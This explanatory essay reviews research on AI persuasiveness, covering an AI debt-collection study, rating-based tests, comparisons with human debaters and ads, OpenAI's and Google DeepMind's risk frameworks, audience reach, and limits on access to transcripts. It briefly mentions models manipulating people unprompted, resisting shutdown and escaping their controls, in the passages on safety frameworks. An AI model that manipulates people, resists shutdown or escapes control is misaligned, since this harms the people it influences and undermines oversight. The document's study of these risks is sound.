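In debt collection, humans clearly beat an AI. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The human callers had strong incentives because part of their pay depended on how much they collected. Unlike the debaters in Study 1 of the expert study, they also soon found out whether they had succeeded.

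Each month, the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger new cases among borrowers who had been late once before. It gave half of these cases to human callers from the start. AI callers handled the rest until humans took over on the sixth day after the payment was due. By day five, the AI had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the humans had. With humans handling all the cases, the gap shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed further over the next 11 months.

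Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments. A poor first call alone doesn't seem to explain this. When the first call came from an inexperienced human or on a weekend, borrowers also paid less at first, but the difference disappeared within days.

The lender's rule was that AI callers kept nearly all debts of 300 yuan (about $42) or less, while humans took over larger ones within six days. In a second comparison, Choi and colleagues looked at debts just above and just below this limit, which should otherwise be very similar. The debts left with the AI had yielded 9 percentage points less after a month and about 5 points less after a year. The gap was largest for borrowers with poor credit scores, perhaps because people with good scores often need only a reminder.

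Promises seem to be part of the explanation. The share of borrowers who promised to pay in the first answered call was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their promise. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less ashamed to break one.

But this AI was much more limited than the models in the expert study. It made its calls from 2021 to 2023 and followed a script, sorting whatever the borrower said into one of seven categories and ending the call if none fitted. One upgrade in 2021 raised the amount the AI collected in the first few days by 3 percentage points, but the humans who took over were left with harder cases and collected less, so the total stayed about the same. The results therefore don't show how a current model would perform.

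Speaking aloud probably wasn't the main problem. Choi and colleagues contrast their results with a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. That AI's success rate fell by about 80 per cent when it said at the start of the call that it was an AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) found in *Voice AI in Firms* that job applicants were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer after an interview with a voice AI, though an interviewer's main job is to collect information, not to persuade.

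The kind of request may matter more. Luo and colleagues' callers made an attractive offer, and customers decided within about a minute. The debt collectors asked people for money they might not have, and could call again the next day. Borrowers in Choi and colleagues' study could also easily tell that the AI's voice was synthetic, whereas nobody told the persuadees in the expert study whether they were talking with a person. The lender could separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of using an outdated one by repeating its experiment with a current model and telling only half of the borrowers that the caller is an AI.

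## Using the results to judge a model's persuasive capability

Experiments with professional fundraisers or debt collectors are slow and expensive, so AI developers often test persuasion in cheaper ways. They can ask people or an AI to rate single messages, or have the model try to persuade another AI.

### How well cheaper tests predict effects on people

In 2024, OpenAI classed its o1 model as a "medium risk" for political persuasion, based mainly on how persuasive raters thought its messages were. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise this method in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, citing research that how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how much it changes people's views. Ratings can therefore greatly overstate or understate a model's persuasiveness. One likely reason is that readers give high marks to well-written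 arguments for things they already believe.

AI judges are even cheaper. Jones and Bergen cite an experiment in which AI models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's. But this shows only that an AI can predict ratings, which are a poor guide to persuasive effects. For example, if an AI judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with people's ratings, the ratings correlate at 0.2 with real changes of mind, and nothing else links the scores to the changes, then the scores correlate with the changes at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

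An AI judge can do better if it learns from real changes of mind, as the model that selected replies in the Levers study did. A judge like this could help a developer compare versions of a model between experiments with people, but it couldn't replace those experiments, because it learns from their results.

OpenAI also tested o1 by having it try to persuade another model to hand over money. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight and see which tactics a model uses. But a model standing in for a person reads 300 words as easily as 50, doesn't get bored, and may already have as much information about the subject as the persuader. The AI in the expert study seems to have beaten the debaters largely by providing more information, and a model might respond to that very differently from a person.

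Anthropic used a better measure in a 2024 test, asking people for their own views before and after they read an argument by a human or an AI. Chen and colleagues still have doubts about the comparison, partly because the people who read human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. The test also used single messages rather than conversations. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that conversations in the Levers study were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than static messages, depending on the model. A single-message test of those models would therefore have found about two-thirds of the effect that conversations had.

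### What a human comparison adds, and what it costs

Even a well-run test of attitude change needs a human comparison on the same task to show whether an effect is unusual. The AI's 12.9 points in the expert study are easier to interpret because champion debaters managed 8.3 on the same issues.

Getting that second number took a lot of work. The expert study ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and involved 7,218 people. Persuader and persuadee had to be online at the same time, so the researchers opened the experiment for four hours a day. For Study 1, they paid the debaters about £13,400 for research, £8,900 in bonuses and £2,500 in prizes. That is about £24 for each of the debaters' 1,030 conversations, not counting their hourly pay for the conversations themselves. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, generating the AI's side of a conversation cost about 5 cents.

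Researchers can save money by using recordings of humans. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. One ad argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. It raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while conversations with four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. But this doesn't show that AI is more persuasive than a human who can reply, because an ad can't answer questions.

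On the other issue, the minimum wage, a fault replaced the ad with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier work, in which a similar ad had an effect of 9.7 points. The people in the two samples differed, so the researchers gave more weight to those in the old sample who resembled people in the new one. Suppose, for example, that an ad moves younger people 4 points and older people 14. Its average effect is 9 points in a sample with equal numbers of each, but 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6 points in a sample that is 80 per cent younger people.

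In the study, reweighting cut the ad's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the AI. This drop of nearly 40 per cent is surprising because the researchers describe the differences between the samples as small. The AI beats the ad either way, but reweighting widens its lead from 3.9 points to 7.7. A developer who reused old human results to save money would face the same uncertainty about the size of the lead.

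New models also appear faster than researchers can test them. Chen and colleagues ran this experiment in August 2025 and had to run another that November because several companies had released newer models. They left the human comparison out of the second experiment because older models had already beaten the ads.

The 2025 paper found no advantage for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet over videos of human advocates. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models, but the conversations also changed. The earlier chatbots had instructions to listen and build rapport, as canvassers do, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words. In August 2025 the chatbots typically wrote 614 words, and in November they typically wrote 757. Given the results when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's length and speed, some of the apparent progress may come from writing more.

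### Whether beating experts would trigger anything

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling severe risks from its models. In the 2023 trial version, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded each from low to critical and, according to Fortune (2025), had said it would not release a model it rated above medium.

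*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the old definition of critical persuasion, under which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The AI in the expert study was well short of this, since it won over 48 per cent of the people who initially opposed a policy, and they had nothing to lose by agreeing.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI didn't specify in this announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. It said it would instead handle persuasion by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, by investigating misuse, and through its Model Spec, a public document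 on how its models should behave.

Under this framework, a model that beats expert humans at persuasion triggers nothing, however large its lead. thezvi accepts that society will have to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Later experiments support him on two of the five criteria by showing that researchers can measure persuasion and that AI can do something expert humans can't. OpenAI's case is stronger on the last criterion. Most of the change in attitudes fades within months, and Costello and colleagues could reverse false beliefs with a second conversation. But people can't take back a vote, and they often can't recover money sent to a scammer.

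OpenAI's policies are still changing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes an overhaul of the framework that began in 2026, though the reported concerns are about hacking and models that escape their controls. OpenAI then revised its Model Spec in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. "Human agency" is now one of its five core values, and models should help users make their own decisions. This rule covers how models behave, so it doesn't limit how persuasive they can be. OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully follow the new version.

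In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own. The definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts.

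This definition doesn't mention human performance, so a model that beat experts wouldn't automatically meet it. The expert study's outcomes, opinions on British policy and how much of £1 to give away, may not count as high-stakes either. The result could still matter, because Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets "alert thresholds", which can draw on test results and expert opinion and are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. A model that crosses one gets a closer assessment and a response plan. Google has also defined a lower level that brings earlier safeguards for some other risks, such as biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

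Google could still release a model that reached the critical level if it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In making that judgement, it can consider what other public models can do, because releasing one more adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. The expert study tested models from four companies, and each could cite the other three companies' models to justify releasing its own, which could leave no company responsible for the risk from persuasion.

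Google also runs its own experiments with people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design that measures participants' attitudes, then randomly assigns them to a baseline without AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions. The researchers then measure attitudes again, along with behaviour, and explain the experiment to participants. The third group helps show how often a model manipulates people unprompted, which the expert study couldn't do. But Google's outline mentions no human persuaders, so these experiments don't seem designed to show whether a model is more persuasive than a person. Google still calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory".

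The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess risks including harmful manipulation. Each company defines the level of risk it will accept, so there is no common threshold for models. The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews evidence for policymakers but imposes no duties, so no experimental result could require action under it.

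### Skill matters less if few people will talk

All of these experiments recruited people who had agreed to take part. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is harder. David Rand, one of Costello's co-authors, also describes getting people to engage with a chatbot as a high bar, in an article from AIhub. The simplest version of the calculation is

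average shift per person invited = share who talk × average shift among those who talk

In Studies 1 and 2 of the expert study, the AI shifted attitudes by about 14 points. If 1 per cent of the people a campaign invites talk to it, and everyone else is unaffected, the average shift per person invited is 0.01 × 14 = 0.14 points. A human canvasser who gets 2 per cent of people to talk and shifts them by only 7 points would achieve the same average. At these rates, getting more people to talk is probably easier than increasing the AI's effect by another 14 points.

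The best available measurement of uptake is close to one per cent. Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 people on Meta's platforms an ad offering $1 to chat with an AI, and 73 of them, or 0.9 per cent, sent the AI at least two messages. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) reports that *Science* magazine used this result in an August 2026 feature on AI persuasion, rounding the audience to 8,000. At this uptake, a 14-point effect among those who chat averages 0.12 points per person who saw the ad.

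Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading one voter. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points per conversation, roughly what they had found five weeks after their first experiment.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| AI chat, through an ordinary Meta ad | $3.68 | $74 |
| AI chat, through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
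| AI chat, with people paid through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The AI's apparent cost advantage over the video depends on how much Chen and colleagues reduced each method's estimated effect. They asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside an experiment, where people can ignore the video. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent. They did not reduce the AI's effect, although people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than those from Prolific. With the median answer, the video's effect would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.05, and its cost per persuaded voter would fall from $100 to about $7, far below that of any of the AI methods. The researchers acknowledge that both assumptions are uncertain.

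The $53 figure also includes people who sent only one message. If only the 73 people who sent at least two messages had been persuaded at the assumed rate, the cost would be about $73.

Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this objection. They point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. Some researchers expect AI to have limited effects for other reasons. According to 虎嗅网, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told *Science* that every new communication technology has prompted similar fears, many of them exaggerated. The sociologist Robb Willer said that human persuasion may already be near its limit after thousands of years of practice, which would leave AI little room to improve on it.

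One reply is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week without being invited, sometimes about politics. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who gained control of an assistant people already trust could use it for mass persuasion. If a tenth of its users asked about an issue and moved only 3 points, the average shift across all users would be 0.3 points, twice that of the campaign above. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

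Human persuaders also have to get people to talk to them. If people are equally willing to talk to either, the AI keeps its full relative advantage, and it can hold a million conversations at once, whereas each canvasser can hold only one. The difficulty of reaching people is therefore a good reason to expect modest effects on society, but it doesn't make a model less capable. It matters least where the persuader already has someone's attention, as in a customer service chat or a romance scam.

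Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that technology this powerful, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, should have had visible effects by now, and finds no evidence that it has. This is consistent with the reach objection, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effects. An ordinary opinion poll can easily be off by 3 points, so it would not detect an average shift of 0.14 points, which could still decide a very close election.

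### Checking a claim that a model "out-persuades humans"

Suppose a developer announces that its new model "out-persuades humans" because the model raised people's agreement with a policy by 12 points and humans raised it by 6. The meaning of this result depends on the details of the experiment.

| Question | Developer's answer | How it changes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | Online workers | Experts might do better. In the expert study, the AI's lead over debaters was only a little more than half its lead over random laypeople. |
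| How did they earn their pay? | Flat fee | Some of the lead may come from humans who didn't try very hard. |
| Honest or deceptive? | Honest | The result doesn't show how well the model could deceive people. Nobody seems to have tested AI against professionals at deception in conversation. |
| Which outcome? | Agreement with a policy | The lead might be larger or smaller for donations, votes or purchases. |
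| Which control group? | None | Some of both effects could come from having a chat or answering the same question twice. |
| Any limits on messages? | None | The lead could disappear in a medium that only allows short, slow messages. |
| Which prompt? | The best of 20 | The 12 points are probably too high. |
| How long afterwards? | Immediately | Most of the effect may be gone within months. |

Without a control group, the difference between the AI's effect and the humans' is more reliable than the ratio between them or either effect on its own. If a chat about something neutral would also have raised agreement by 2 points, the true effects are 10 points for the AI and 4 for the humans, rather than 12 and 6. The AI's lead is still 6 points, but it is two and a half times as persuasive as the humans instead of twice.

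Picking the best of 20 prompts exaggerates the AI's effect because the top prompt scored highest partly by chance. Suppose all 20 prompts are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The highest estimate will then be about 1.9 points too high on average, which would account for nearly a third of the AI's lead. The developer can correct for this by testing the top prompt again on new people.

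Testing a model with only one prompt can underestimate its persuasive capability. In the August 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues tested four models both with the Levers study's instructions to persuade with information and with a plain instruction to persuade. GPT-4.1 had an effect of 12.7 percentage points with the information prompt and 17.1 with the plain one, while the other three models did slightly better with the information prompt. A developer who tested GPT-4.1 only with the information prompt, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, would have underestimated its effect by about a quarter.

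How much each answer matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone assessing the risk of fraud needs results for deceptive persuasion. They should worry if the developer tried only one prompt, since criminals will try many. A charity that wants to replace its canvassers should care more about whether people donate and keep giving. A large effect on attitudes towards pensions gives either only indirect evidence.

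### What outsiders can't check in the expert study

The expert study answers most of these questions in detail, and the researchers have published their code and enough data to reproduce every reported result. But they have released only 24 of the nearly 19,000 conversation transcripts. A policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the study and employs several of its authors, doesn't allow them to share the rest with third parties.

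Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons for the policy. The transcripts often contain personal information, and someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive AI. The Levers study suggests that the second risk is real, because its model for selecting replies learned from such data.

The policy makes the claim counts particularly hard to verify. Software counted the claims in the transcripts, so outsiders can check the calculations that link the counts to persuasion, but not the counts themselves. If the software missed more of the humans' claims than of the AI's, the AI's advantage in claims would look too large. Outsiders also can't test other explanations that require reading the conversations, such as whether the AI responded better to people's objections or whether its true claims were misleadingly selective.

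The 24 examples are too few to settle such questions. If the software made a serious mistake in a tenth of all conversations, a random sample of 24 would still have an 8 per cent chance (0.9²⁴) of including none of those conversations. The main finding, that AI beat the human persuaders, is much less affected by this limitation because it depends on the persuadees' own ratings and donations rather than on anyone's reading of the transcripts.

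The institute could allow more checking without publishing the transcripts. Outside researchers could send in code for the institute to run on the full set and receive only the totals. The institute could also let a few approved researchers read a random sample on its own computers. Releasing the transcripts without the persuasion scores would make them less useful for training a persuasive AI, but it wouldn't protect the people who had revealed personal details in them.
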